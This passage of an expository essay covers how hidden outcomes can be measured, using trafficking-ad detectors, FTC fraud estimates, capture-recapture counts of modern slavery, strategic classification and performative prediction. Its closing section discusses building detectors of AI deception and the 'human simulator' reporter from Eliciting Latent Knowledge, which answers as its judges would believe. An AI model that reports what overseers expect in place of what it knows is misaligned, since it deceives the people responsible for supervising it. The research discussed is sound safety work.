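A detector's mistakes mostly harm sex workers who are not trafficked. Buonaguidi (2025), in *Between Opportunities, Anti-Trafficking, and Techno-Solutionist Pushes*, describes online advertisements as crucial to their working lives. Lugo-Graulich warns that efforts to find victims can lead to excessive surveillance, officials treating people as victims even when those people say they are not, and the loss of tools that sex workers use to stay safe.

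Some red flags for trafficking are safety measures. Sex workers in Lugo-Graulich's focus group said they screen clients to avoid dangerous ones, specify where to meet to keep control of the encounter, and sometimes work in pairs for protection. A detector that treated these habits as signs of trafficking would direct police to some of the workers who take the most care.

The response to a flag matters as much as the error rate. In one kind of sting operation, officers choose advertisements that stand out and contact the person advertised while posing as a client. Selling sex is illegal in most of the United States, so a woman whom a program wrongly flags as a victim could end up with a criminal record. An offer of confidential help from a support organisation would do less harm, although she would still learn that someone has been watching her advertisements.

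### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A fair test would compare how often each way of choosing advertisements leads to trafficking, rather than how well a program agrees with a label. A support organisation could take the 200 advertisements a program ranks highest, 200 chosen by experienced investigators, and 200 picked at random. Trained staff would offer each person advertised a confidential conversation, without knowing which list the advertisement came from. If they found trafficking behind 30 of the program's choices, 15 of the investigators' and 10 of the random ones, sceptics would have to accept that the program can rank leads. The random list would also give a rough idea of how many victims the other two lists miss.

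The test would be hard to run. Some victims would not reply or would deny being trafficked, and a trafficker might answer the phone. The organisation would also contact many people who did not need its help. But the test would include advertisements that neither police nor a program found suspicious. Lugo-Graulich's sample could not include these because it consisted of investigated cases.

Survivors' own advertisements could provide another test, with less risk to people still in danger. Willing survivors could identify which advertisements a trafficker had posted and which they had posted themselves while working independently. Other sex workers could contribute theirs for comparison. Researchers would match the traffickers' advertisements with the others by city, website and year, then test whether a program could tell the two groups apart. Comparing both kinds of advertisement for the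 same woman would be especially informative, because her age and appearance would change little between them.

Survivors who come forward may differ from victims whom nobody has found, so success would not show how many hidden victims the program could detect. Failure would be more informative, because a program's inability to distinguish coerced from independent work, even with reliable labels and well-matched examples, would be strong evidence for Giommoni's view that the advertisements alone are not enough.

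## Whether reported cases can reveal how many are hidden

Even if no program can tell which advertisements involve trafficking, researchers might still be able to estimate how many victims there are. Those who correct for missing labels think existing records often contain enough information to do this. Those who favour random investigations think someone has to investigate cases directly. Simple arithmetic shows that records alone are never enough, so the two groups actually disagree about which extra evidence or assumption to trust.

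### Two hospitals with identical charts

Suppose two hospitals each treat 10,000 women. At Northside, 10% of the women have a violent partner, and 30% of those women have the violence on their charts. At Southside, 30% have a violent partner, and 10% of those have it on their charts. The recorded rate is the same:

Northside: 10% × 30% = 3%

Southside: 30% × 10% = 3%.

Each hospital has 300 recorded cases. If the charts also match in every other respect, any method of estimating prevalence from them will give both hospitals the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one. A hundred times as many patients would not help, since both hospitals would then have 30,000 recorded cases. Prevalence is therefore not identifiable from the charts, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its value.

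Adding features does not help either. Let r(x) be the recorded risk of patients with features x. Any true risk π(x) between r(x) and 1 fits the charts perfectly if the disclosure rate is r(x)/π(x), because the two multiply to r(x). The table shows this for a hospital with equal numbers of childless women and mothers, whose recorded risks are 5% and 1% respectively.

| True risk, childless women | Their disclosure rate | True risk, mothers | Their disclosure rate | Overall prevalence |
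|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 3% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 2% | 30% |

Even if a program predicted these charts perfectly, its developer could not tell which row describes the hospital. Assuming that everyone discloses at the same rate c would rule out the last two rows, but it would not reveal the level of violence. The true risks would be 5%/c and 1%/c, and any c from 5% to 100% would fit the charts.

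### What older Americans lose to fraud

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, estimated in October 2026 that they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, a roughly ninefold range (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

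The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), the previous annual report, explains how the agency produced a similar range for 2024, from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. Both ends rely on research by Devesh Raval, an FTC economist, who compared the names of victims in nine FTC fraud cases with the agency's complaints database. Raval found that 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

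For people of all ages, the two calculations are:

high estimate = $154 million / 0.02 + $12.6 billion / 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

low estimate = $154 million / 0.02 + $791 million / 0.067 + $11.8 billion / 1 ≈ $31 billion.

The first term in each estimate covers losses under $1,000. The high estimate then applies the 6.7% rate to all larger losses. The low estimate applies it only to losses between $1,000 and $10,000, and assumes that everyone who lost more than $10,000 complained. The FTC then calculates older people's share of each part, assuming that people who left their age off a complaint were about as old as others who lost similar sums.

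The two estimates are therefore the same for losses below $10,000 and differ only in the reporting rate used for larger ones. The next table uses the FTC's figures to show what estimates other rates would give.

| Assumed share of losses of $10,000 or more that people report | Estimated losses of older Americans in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 100% (the FTC's low estimate) | $10.1 billion |
| 50% | About $15 billion |
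| 20% | About $30 billion |
| 6.7% (the FTC's high estimate) | $81.5 billion |
| 3% | About $170 billion |

Neither end of the FTC's range is a true limit. It is hard to believe that every victim of a large fraud complains, and the 6.7% rate comes from much smaller frauds. The truth probably lies between them, because people who lose more have more reason to complain. But shame could stop someone who lost a retirement fund to a romance scam from complaining. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, quotes the FTC's warning that underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood". In 2025, losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports but 70% of the money reported lost, so most of the estimate depends on the reporting rate that the FTC knows least about.

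The trend is uncertain for the same reason. Reported losses rose fivefold between 2020 and 2025, and Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that the number of older people reporting six-figure losses rose nearly sixfold. Fraudsters may have taken much more money, or victims may have become more willing to report their losses. The FTC cites evidence that making its reporting website easier to use substantially increased complaints, possibly with the largest increase among older people.

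### Multipliers and the victims who deny it

A simpler way to estimate the hidden total is to divide the reported losses by a single reporting rate. In surveys that the FTC cites, 4.8% of people who had experienced a fraud said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles complaints about companies). Dividing by that rate multiplies reported losses by about 21, which would turn $3 billion into more than $60 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the true cost of online crime, for people of all ages, at just over seven times the losses reported to the FBI. That implies a reporting rate of about 14%, which would turn the same $3 billion into about $21 billion.

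Both multipliers apply one reporting rate to every loss, so they too assume constant disclosure. The surveys behind the 4.8% figure mostly covered small frauds. The median loss in the 2017 survey was $100, and few people will fill in a form to report a $100 loss. A multiplier of 21 is therefore probably much too high for losses as large as a house. The estimates may also count different things, since GAO reports that federal agencies have no common definition of a scam.

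The 4.8% figure could also be wrong in the opposite direction, because it is a share of the people who told an interviewer about a fraud, and some victims deny it. In the NASD Investor Education Foundation's survey of known victims, the least successful wording drew only a third as many admissions as the most successful, so it must have missed about two-thirds of the victims or more. If a survey misses half of all victims, and none of those had complained to anyone, a measured complaint rate of 4.8% is really 2.4%, and the multiplier should be 42.

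Raval's method avoids this problem because it starts from case records rather than victims' answers. But the FTC may choose whom to sue partly by how many customers have complained. If so, victims of other frauds complain less often than the nine cases suggest, and the true losses are larger than estimated.

### Evidence that could tell the hospitals apart

A group of patients known to disclose fully would help to estimate how many cases are hidden. Suppose every abused woman who sees a particular midwife tells her the truth, and 10% of the midwife's patients report violence. The prevalence among her patients is then 10%, but the hospital's prevalence is the same only if her patients are as likely as the others to have a violent partner. Such a group could also provide the absolute level of violence, which PURPLE's comparison between groups does not give. But it is hard to know that any group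 discloses fully. The FTC's low estimate assumes that the people who lost the most do, without evidence.

A random investigation needs no such group. If an investigator examined 100 patients chosen at random at each, she would find about 10 abused women at Northside and 30 at Southside. This relies on her finding every case, an assumption that failed badly when American tax auditors examined the very rich. The estimate of corporate fraud from Arthur Andersen's former clients also depended on those companies being no more dishonest than others.

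If nobody can investigate at random, a second list of cases may serve instead. Suppose a women's refuge knows 200 of the abused patients at each hospital. If a woman known to the refuge is neither more nor less likely than other abused women to have the violence on her chart, 30% of the 200 will have it on their charts at Northside, and 10% at Southside. The lists will have 60 women in common at Northside and 20 at Southside. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture, because biologists first used it to count fish. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, give the standard formula:

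total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both.

This gives 300 × 200/60 = 1,000 abused women at Northside and 300 × 200/20 = 3,000 at Southside, which are the true figures.

The formula works only if the lists are independent. If doctors at Northside send the women they identify to the refuge, the overlap might be 120, and the estimate falls to 500. If women who have found the refuge stop going to hospital, the overlap might be 20, and the estimate rises to 3,000. The analyst again has two explanations for the same data, because an overlap of 20 could mean 3,000 victims and independent lists, or 1,000 victims and lists that share fewer people than independent lists would.

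Women who tell nobody cause an error that is harder to correct. Suppose half of Northside's 1,000 abused women would never tell anyone, while each of the other 500 has a 60% chance of appearing on the charts and a 40% chance of being known to the refuge. The lists again have 300 and 200 names, but now 120 women appear on both, and the formula gives 500, which leaves out all the women who would never tell anyone. Binette and Steorts prove that differences in how visible people are always lower a two-list estimate, provided that each person is as likely to appear on one list as on the other.

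Analysts can reduce this error if recorded features explain the differences. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, is part of a line of research that takes this approach. But some relevant features, such as how frightened a woman is, rarely appear in hospital charts.

### Counting victims of modern slavery in Britain

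Multiple systems estimation extends capture-recapture to three or more lists. The British government used it to estimate that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. (Modern slavery means exploitation that a person cannot refuse or leave because of threats, violence, coercion or deception, and includes trafficking.) The estimate formed part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Bernard Silverman, the statistician who made it, later tested how robust it was. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) gives the data, which consist of six lists containing 2,744 people, only 252 of whom appear on more than one list.

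Applying the two-list formula to some pairs of these lists shows why independence matters.

| Lists | People on each | People on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and police forces | 94 and 1,102 | 21 | 4,900 |
| Charities and police forces | 567 and 1,102 | 65 | 9,600 |
| Government bodies and police forces | 807 and 1,102 | 75 | 11,900 |
| Charities and government bodies | 567 and 807 | 25 | 18,300 |
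| Local authorities and the general public | 94 and 336 | 0 | No finite answer |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. Local authorities and police probably refer cases to each other, which would make the first estimate too low.

With six lists, an analyst can allow for some of these links. Silverman started with a model in which all the lists were independent, then added links between pairs of lists as long as they clearly improved the fit. This gave an estimate of 11,400 victims, with a 95% interval of 10,000 to 13,200. He also tried another published method, which averages over many models, and merged two of the lists so that it could run. It gave a central estimate of 23,000, with an interval of 10,400 to 33,300. When he also left out the reports from the general public, that estimate fell to 11,400. Those reports may lack the details needed to match people across lists,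 and missed matches make the overlap look too small and the estimated total too large.

Estimates for the Netherlands were even less stable. Silverman's original method estimated 60,300 victims of trafficking there between 2010 and 2015. Merging the two smallest lists raised the estimate to 146,000, although the victims were the same. The same merge lowered a third method's estimate from 150,300 to 49,100. Silverman then developed a method that gave more stable estimates on these datasets. It estimated the British total at about 12,300, with a 95% interval of roughly 11,000 to 14,000.

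A steady estimate can still be inaccurate, however, and in 2019 Whitehead and colleagues publicly challenged the assumptions behind such estimates, while Vincent and colleagues defended them. Binette and Steorts tried to make progress on the dispute by testing the methods on totals they already knew. For example, 94 people are on the British local authorities' list, and 40 of them are also on other lists. The researchers used each method to estimate the 94 from those 40 alone. Across ten such tests, the typical estimate from the best method, which grew out of Silverman's original work, was about 14% too low, and its 95% intervals contained the true total nine times out of ten. The worst method's estimates were typically about 40% too low.

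Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging. The main limitation, they explain, is that every person in the tests was known to at least one organisation, so the tests cannot show how the methods handle victims whom nobody has found. Testing a correction by hiding known cases has the same weakness.

Adding more lists does not remove that weakness. Binette and Steorts prove that no method can reliably recover the total without an assumption linking the chance of appearing on no list to the patterns among people who appear on at least one. The data cannot be used to test that assumption. The usual assumption is that no interaction involves all the lists at once. If it is false, the estimated number of unseen people can be too high or too low by an unknown factor. In one of their examples, three-quarters of victims are on no list and people differ fairly little in how visible they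 are, yet the estimate is only about half the true total. Using more than three lists barely improves it.

Newer models relax some of the other assumptions. *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) allows for one-way effects between lists, and for lists that prevent a person from appearing on any other, as might happen when a charity moves a victim to a safe house. The model treats known cases more realistically, but its estimate still depends on an assumption about people on no list.

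The British estimate is therefore good evidence that the authorities knew of only a minority of victims, but much weaker evidence for any particular total. It probably leaves out people whom no organisation had a realistic chance of meeting. Failing to recognise the same person on two lists raises the estimate, and so does wrongly recording people as victims, since few of them will appear on a second list.

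### Reporting the range that the data allow

An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can report every answer that fits the data. If 3% of patients have violence on their charts, and no entry is false, prevalence is somewhere between 3% and 100%. That is correct but nearly useless. A modest assumption about disclosure narrows it. If the disclosure rate lies between a low value a and a high value b, then

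recorded rate / b ≤ prevalence ≤ recorded rate / a.

If staff are confident that between 10% and 50% of abused patients enter the record, prevalence is between 6% and 30%. That range is still wide, but it is enough to justify hiring a social worker at a hospital that would do so if prevalence were above 5%. A hospital whose threshold is 15% needs more evidence.

Ranges can also show when a comparison is unreliable. Suppose that 30% to 60% of abused childless women disclose the abuse, and 5% to 25% of abused mothers do. If the recorded risk is 5% for childless women and 1% for mothers, the true risk is between 8% and 17% for childless women and between 4% and 20% for mothers. The ranges overlap, so the hospital cannot tell which group suffers more violence.

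The same approach works for a program's test scores. If a program flags 100 women and 20 of them have violence recorded on their charts, its true precision is at least 20%. If at most half of the abused women it flags disclose the abuse, its precision is at least 40%.

A range also shows which missing fact is worth collecting. For fraud, it is the reporting rate among people who lose $10,000 or more, which Raval's nine cases did not cover. Suppose investigators used the seized records of several large investment frauds to trace 500 such people and found that 100 had complained. The reporting rate would be 20%, give or take 3.5 points. If those victims were typical and the FTC's rates for smaller losses are right, the range for 2024 would narrow from $10.1–$81.5 billion to about $27–$36 billion.

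## Whether using a model changes what people hide

A reporting rate can go out of date. If 20% of people with large fraud losses complain this year, more may complain next year if they hear that complaints lead to refunds, or fewer if they hear that complaints lead to a call to the victim's children. A predictive model can also change how many people disclose something, because it changes what happens to them after they do. A hospital that corrects its charts with a disclosure rate measured before it adopted a model may be using the wrong rate.

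Researchers who correct records for what people hide usually treat a population's disclosure rate as fixed. Those who want to make disclosure safer think the rate depends on the consequences of disclosing. If they are right, any correction stays accurate only as long as those consequences stay the same.

### A published rule and the people who respond to it

Strategic classification means learning a decision rule when subjects will change what they show in response to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant.

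1. The Jury publishes a rule that gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. The Contestant, who knows the rule, may change a person's features, but each change has a cost.
3. The Jury applies the rule to the changed features. It succeeds if the result matches what the person's original features deserved.

Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so the Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. For example, a school might notice that children from homes with many books do well and start selecting pupils by the number of books they have at home. Parents can then get their children admitted by buying books that nobody will read.

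The same reasoning applies to a tax office. In an invented example, the office scores 1,000 businesses from 0 to 100 on how well their accounts match other records, and the scores are evenly spread. The 400 businesses that score below 40 are evading tax, and the other 600 are honest. The office audits every business below a published threshold. Avoiding an audit is worth $2,000 to a business, and raising its score with extra paperwork, genuine or forged, costs $100 per point.

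At that price, a business will buy up to 20 points. If the threshold is 40, evaders who score between 20 and 40 will buy their way past it. To stop them, the office must raise the threshold by

gain / cost per point = $2,000 / $100 = 20 points.

| Threshold | Evaders who avoid an audit | Honest businesses that have to buy points | Average cost to those honest businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 0 | None |
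| 50 | 100 | 100 | $500 |
| 60 | 0 | 200 | $1,000 |

At a threshold of 60, the office makes no mistakes, but 200 honest businesses have to spend money to get the decision they deserve. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this cost the social burden, and average it over everyone who deserves a favourable decision. Here it rises from zero to $83 and then to $333 per honest business. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in accuracy over the best rule that ignores gaming also increases this burden. They suggest that many institutions should choose an intermediate threshold.

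The burden is heavier for honest people who find it harder to raise their scores. Suppose large firms have their own accountants and pay only $50 a point, so they will buy up to 40 points, while small shops still pay $100. At a threshold of 70, large evaders who score between 30 and 40 buy enough points to avoid an audit. Honest shops that score between 40 and 50 would have to spend more than $2,000 to reach 70, so they accept an audit. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, find this pattern in a more general model, even when the decision-maker knows each group's costs. Subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off, because the decision-maker may respond with a stricter rule.

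Finding the best rule can also be difficult. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs with a simple structure, but they prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that there is probably no efficient method even for finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

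Checking what people submit may work better than raising the threshold. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the game. A subject stops faking a feature when

probability of detection × loss if detected ≥ saving from faking.

In one example, earning a genuine credential costs a loan applicant 0.6 and inventing assets costs 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. Being caught costs 2. The applicant fakes if the lender detects 5% of fakes, which makes the expected loss 0.1, but earns the credential if the lender detects 40%, which makes it 0.8. The applicant's choice changes at a detection rate of 20%, where the expected loss equals the 0.4 saved by faking.

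The tax office could likewise keep its threshold at 40 and check the paperwork of some businesses that pass. A 10% chance of losing $20,000 would cancel the $2,000 gain from forgery, and honest businesses would not have to buy points. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti advise against more checking than deterrence requires, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who takes that harm into account will prefer frequent checks and milder penalties.

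### Leaving information out

Many people hide a fact by leaving a question blank rather than forging an answer. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) study this in American college admissions. Applicants can submit scores from the SAT, the ACT or both. Those who took both can leave out a bad score, and the college cannot tell them from applicants who took only one test.

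In one example, a college chooses applicants by their SAT and ACT scores, each either high or low. If nobody withheld a score, the college would do best to accept everyone with a high SAT score and people who took only the ACT and scored high. It would reject people with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. But those people can leave out the SAT, which makes their applications identical to those of the high scorers who took only the ACT. The college must then accept both groups or reject both. Rejecting both causes fewer mistakes in this example, so the best rule rejects everyone who took only the ACT, even those with high scores.

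If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could prevent hiding by rejecting incomplete applications, but some honest applicants have a score missing. Krishnaswamy and colleagues design rules under which withholding a score never helps. One of their methods lets each score add to an applicant's total but never reduce it, so a blank can't be better than a score.

A hospital has a harder problem. Many charts contain no answer about violence because nobody asked, so staff can't treat a blank as a sign that the patient is hiding something. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also assume the college can learn from past applicants who reported their scores truthfully and for whom it knows the right decision. A hospital that wants to predict violence has no such set of patients.

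### When the subject controls the label

Changing the features shown to a fixed rule is different from changing the label that trains the next rule. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the Jury, which sets the rule, learns from correctly labelled examples. That is reasonable for a bank, because an applicant who exaggerates his income may spoil one lending decision, but the bank will later see whether he repays the loan. When a woman hides violence from her doctor, her record gets the wrong label, and the hospital then uses that label to train and test its next model.

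Some subjects falsify both their features and their label. If a dishonest firm forges its accounts well enough to avoid an investigation, its features are false and its record also shows no fraud.

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) comes closer to the problem of hidden labels. Its learner requests labels for only a few subjects, who may have altered their features, and it tolerates a small share of labels that conflict with the best rule. This could suit a tax office that can pay for a few thorough audits. In a hospital, getting a label usually means asking the patient, who may have a reason to lie.

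A small model shows how labels can respond to consequences. Suppose an abused woman expects help worth *b* if she tells a doctor. With probability *q*, telling also leads to an intervention that she does not want, such as a report to child-protection services, which would do her harm *k*. She tells if

*b* > *q* × *k*.

The harm differs from woman to woman. Someone in a custody dispute may have far more to lose than someone without children. If *k* is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum *K*, then

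disclosure rate = *b* / (*qK*),

up to a limit of 100%. Let *b* be 10 and *K* be 100. If a fifth of disclosures lead to an intervention, women tell when *k* is below 50, which is half of them. If the hospital adopts a model that raises the share of interventions to a half, only women with *k* below 20 tell, and the disclosure rate falls to 20%.

If 10% of patients are abused and the share of them who disclose it falls from 50% to 20% after a new policy, the charts will show abuse in 5% of patients before the policy and 2% after it. A hospital that still divides by the old disclosure rate of 50% will estimate prevalence at 4%. It may conclude that the policy has cut violence by more than half, when the only change is that women with more to lose have stopped disclosing abuse.

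### Whether repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, and the higher payments may then cause one. Organisations often respond to such changes by retraining the model on new data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data produced by its own use gives the same model.

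Retraining does not always reach a stable model. Suppose the hospital's model predicts the rate of recorded violence, and staff report each disclosure to the authorities with a probability of ten times the predicted rate. When the model predicts 5%, staff report half of all disclosures, so 20% of abused women tell them and the charts show 2%. The retrained model predicts 2%, so staff report a fifth of disclosures, half of abused women tell them, and the charts show 5% again. The predictions alternate between 5% and 2% forever, and each is wrong for the year the hospital uses it.

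Predictions can settle if the policy responds less strongly to them. If the chance of a report is 20% plus twice the predicted rate, a prediction of 5% leads to successive recorded rates of 3.3%, 3.8% and 3.6%, and the predictions settle at about 3.7%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. Training minimises a penalty for errors, called the loss; γ measures how strongly the loss curves, and β limits how quickly its slope changes as the data or the model changes. If the hospital uses squared error, γ and β are equal, so a change of one percentage point in the prediction must move the recorded rate by less than one point. Such a change moves the rate by at most half a point under the gentler policy, but can move it by about two and a half points under the steep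 one.

A stable model can still be badly wrong. Once its predictions have settled at 3.7%, they match the charts every year and so pass any test based on the charts, even though 10% of the women are abused.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, explains what retraining settles on. He divides the average outcome into a part that does not depend on the model, the stable signal, and a response to the current prediction:

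average outcome = stable signal + feedback × current prediction.

If the feedback is between −1 and 1, retraining with squared error settles at

stable signal / (1 − feedback).

When feedback is too strong for retraining to settle, a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions makes it settle on a multiple of the stable signal. In Hardt's example of a video platform, the stable signal might be a video's quality, and the feedback comes from promoting videos with high predicted viewership.

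When people hide facts, the stable signal already includes the effect of their concealment. In the example of childless women and mothers, the two groups have the same true risk but recorded risks of 5% and 1%. With a feedback of −0.5, retraining would make the predictions settle at 3.3% and 0.7%, preserving the false fivefold difference.

Hardt also shows that an analyst can calculate the feedback from three successive models if nothing else changes in the meantime. A hospital could use this to learn whether its predictions discourage disclosure, but not how much violence patients were already hiding.

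The problem is harder when the model also determines whose labels are seen. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proposes training on the worst case for the unseen labels, within known upper and lower limits on how often they are positive. Retraining then stays within a bounded distance of the stable model, and narrower limits reduce that distance. In a lending simulation, the method did almost as well as retraining with all the labels. A hospital would need evidence from outside its charts to set the limits.

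### What reporting laws and advertisers show

The best evidence that consequences affect disclosure comes from mandatory reporting laws rather than predictive models. These laws require certain people, such as doctors and teachers, to tell the authorities when they suspect abuse. In 2015, researchers surveyed 2,462 survivors of partner violence who had contacted an American hotline through its online chat. About 35% said they had at some point avoided asking someone for help because they feared that person would have to report the abuse. They most often avoided asking friends and relatives, followed closely by doctors and therapists.

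*Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence* found that almost two in five women would have been less likely to contact a shelter if they had known a report would follow. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a review of reporting duties in several countries, describes similar reluctance among adolescents in India, where every adult must report child sexual abuse.

In *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026) interviewed survivors who had been sexually assaulted between the ages of 12 and 17. In the American state they studied, specialist nurses who treated these patients had to notify child-protection services, which had to forward the case to police and prosecutors. Of 21 survivors, 16 avoided formal help because of mandatory reporting, and two more would have done so if they had known about it. The other three sought help anyway because they had very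 specific needs. Disclosure can therefore fall when a rule becomes better known, even if the rule stays the same.

These studies do not reliably show how large the effect is. Everyone in the survey had contacted a hotline, and most of Shaw and colleagues' participants came through crisis centres and similar organisations, so people who told nobody are probably underrepresented. The studies also rely on survivors' own accounts of what deterred them and do not compare disclosure before and after a law changed. Still, a model that makes an unwanted report more likely would give patients the same reason to stay silent. They could be deterred without understanding the model, by hearing from a neighbour what happened after she told a doctor.

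People can also disclose more when the consequences change, as companies may have done when the British accounts regulator began examining some of them without waiting for a complaint.

Online advertisements for sex provide some evidence that people change the features a model uses. Rivas and colleagues cite earlier research in which traffickers keep changing their coded language to avoid detection, so a model trained on old advertisements soon becomes outdated. Standard programs for picking out names, places and phone numbers performed poorly on the disguised text, so the researchers had to train their own on 1,810 labelled advertisements. This shows that advertisers disguise information, but not that they do so in response to a particular model. Independent sex workers may also have reasons to avoid police or a website's moderators. If police began to rely on disguised phone numbers, which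 predicted trafficking in American case files, traffickers could stop disguising them.

### When severe punishment makes accusations uninformative

Severe punishment can also change how well an accusation indicates guilt. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) analyses a game that could describe a supervisor and his workers. Each worker knows whether he abused her, but not whether he abused the others. Some workers may want him dismissed for other reasons, and anyone who accuses him faces retaliation if he keeps his job. The company dismisses him if the accusations make it sufficiently likely that he abused at least one worker.

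Suppose there are two workers, and dismissal would cost the supervisor far more than he gains from abuse.

1. The company cannot act on a single accusation. If it did, the supervisor would be too afraid to abuse anyone, so the company would know that any accusation was false and would ignore it.
2. The company therefore acts only if both workers accuse him. He can abuse one of them at little risk, so he abuses at most one.
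3. An abused worker realises that he probably left her colleague alone and that her colleague is unlikely to support her. She expects retaliation, which makes her less willing to accuse him.
4. A worker he did not abuse thinks it more likely that he abused her colleague. If she has a grudge, she is more willing to accuse him because she expects support.

As the punishment becomes more severe, abused and unharmed workers come to make accusations at nearly the same rate, so the company learns almost nothing from an accusation. If it must be 90% certain of abuse before dismissing a supervisor, it can reach that certainty only if the supervisor was already about 90% likely to have abused someone. In this model, a harsh penalty therefore leads to frequent abuse.

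The result requires that there be more than one potential accuser, that accusers face retaliation when their accusations fail, and that the company combine the accusations into one judgement about whether the accused has abused anyone. With a single potential accuser, a more severe punishment instead makes the accusation more informative and abuse rarer.

The main remedy is to judge each accusation separately. The supervisor then has no reason to limit himself to one victim, so a worker's own experience no longer suggests that her colleague's was different. Accusations become informative, and severe punishment deters abuse. But the rule can produce verdicts that look wrong. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) gives the example of a defendant who is 80% likely to have committed each of two independent offences. A court that requires 90% certainty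 for each offence acquits him of both, although he is 96% likely to have committed at least one.

A milder punishment can also help, because the company can then sometimes act on one accusation. Abuse becomes less common, but supervisors who do abuse someone tend to have more victims. Rewarding a worker who is the only one to accuse a supervisor compensates her for retaliation, but it costs money and could encourage collusion. Some reporting systems keep an accusation secret until someone else accuses the same person. This protects victims from retaliation but also lets people with grudges make false accusations safely. Garbling has a similar weakness, because it protects malicious accusers as well as honest ones.

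Pei and Strulovici's result is theoretical, and real workers may not reason this carefully about their colleagues. But if a company used a model to combine complaints into one risk score and dismissed supervisors with high scores, it would be making the kind of combined judgement that can make complaints uninformative. It would then train the next version of the model on those complaints.

### Measuring disclosure after a model is in use

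A hospital group with 20 clinics could measure how a model affects disclosure by introducing it at ten chosen at random. Apart from chance differences, violence should be equally common among patients at both sets of clinics. Suppose nurses ask about violence in the same way everywhere, and record it for 3% of patients at clinics without the model and 2% at clinics with it. The model has then reduced disclosure by a third, whatever the true prevalence.

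The hospital group should randomise clinics rather than patients. If the model were used on only half of a clinic's patients, the other half would also hear what happened to them. The Colorado trial of a child-protection tool had this limitation because it randomised households that all dealt with the same agency. It could show whether the scores improved decisions, but not whether families throughout the county became more guarded.

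The comparison between clinics measures only the change in disclosure. To find the level of disclosure, the hospital would need a gold-standard sample collected after the model came into use, and a new one whenever the consequences of disclosing changed substantially.

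## AI systems that conceal their own states: the problem of labelling deception

A gold-standard sample requires a way to learn the truth without relying on the subject's word. Researchers who study AI systems now need such samples too, because they want to build deception detectors, which predict from a system's text or internal activity whether it is deliberately trying to mislead someone. To train or test a detector, they need examples they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. The true label, y, is 1 if the system is trying to mislead and 0 if it is not, and the system may be hiding the answer.

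Most of this research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Developers then train them further, often by rewarding answers that human judges approve of.

### A model that learns what its judge believes

Christiano, Cotra and Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, described an early version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the AI's calculations must take the tampering into account, so the AI has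 information that people need but cannot see.

The developers therefore add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters could answer these cases correctly. A "direct translator" puts the AI's own information about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

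Suppose people label 1,000 simple cases and get 10 of them wrong. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990, so training favours the simulator. If people make no mistakes, both match every label, so the data don't favour either. The two then differ only when the AI finds a plan that fools people, in which case the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

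A hospital's program makes a similar substitution when it learns to predict which women have violence recorded on their charts instead of which women have a violent partner. Correct labels for a random sample of patients would expose this mistake, but the reporter can go wrong even if every training label is correct, because people can label only the cases they understand. A guard could open the vault from time to time, as a tax office audits people at random, but this would help only if the guard could recognise a fake diamond.

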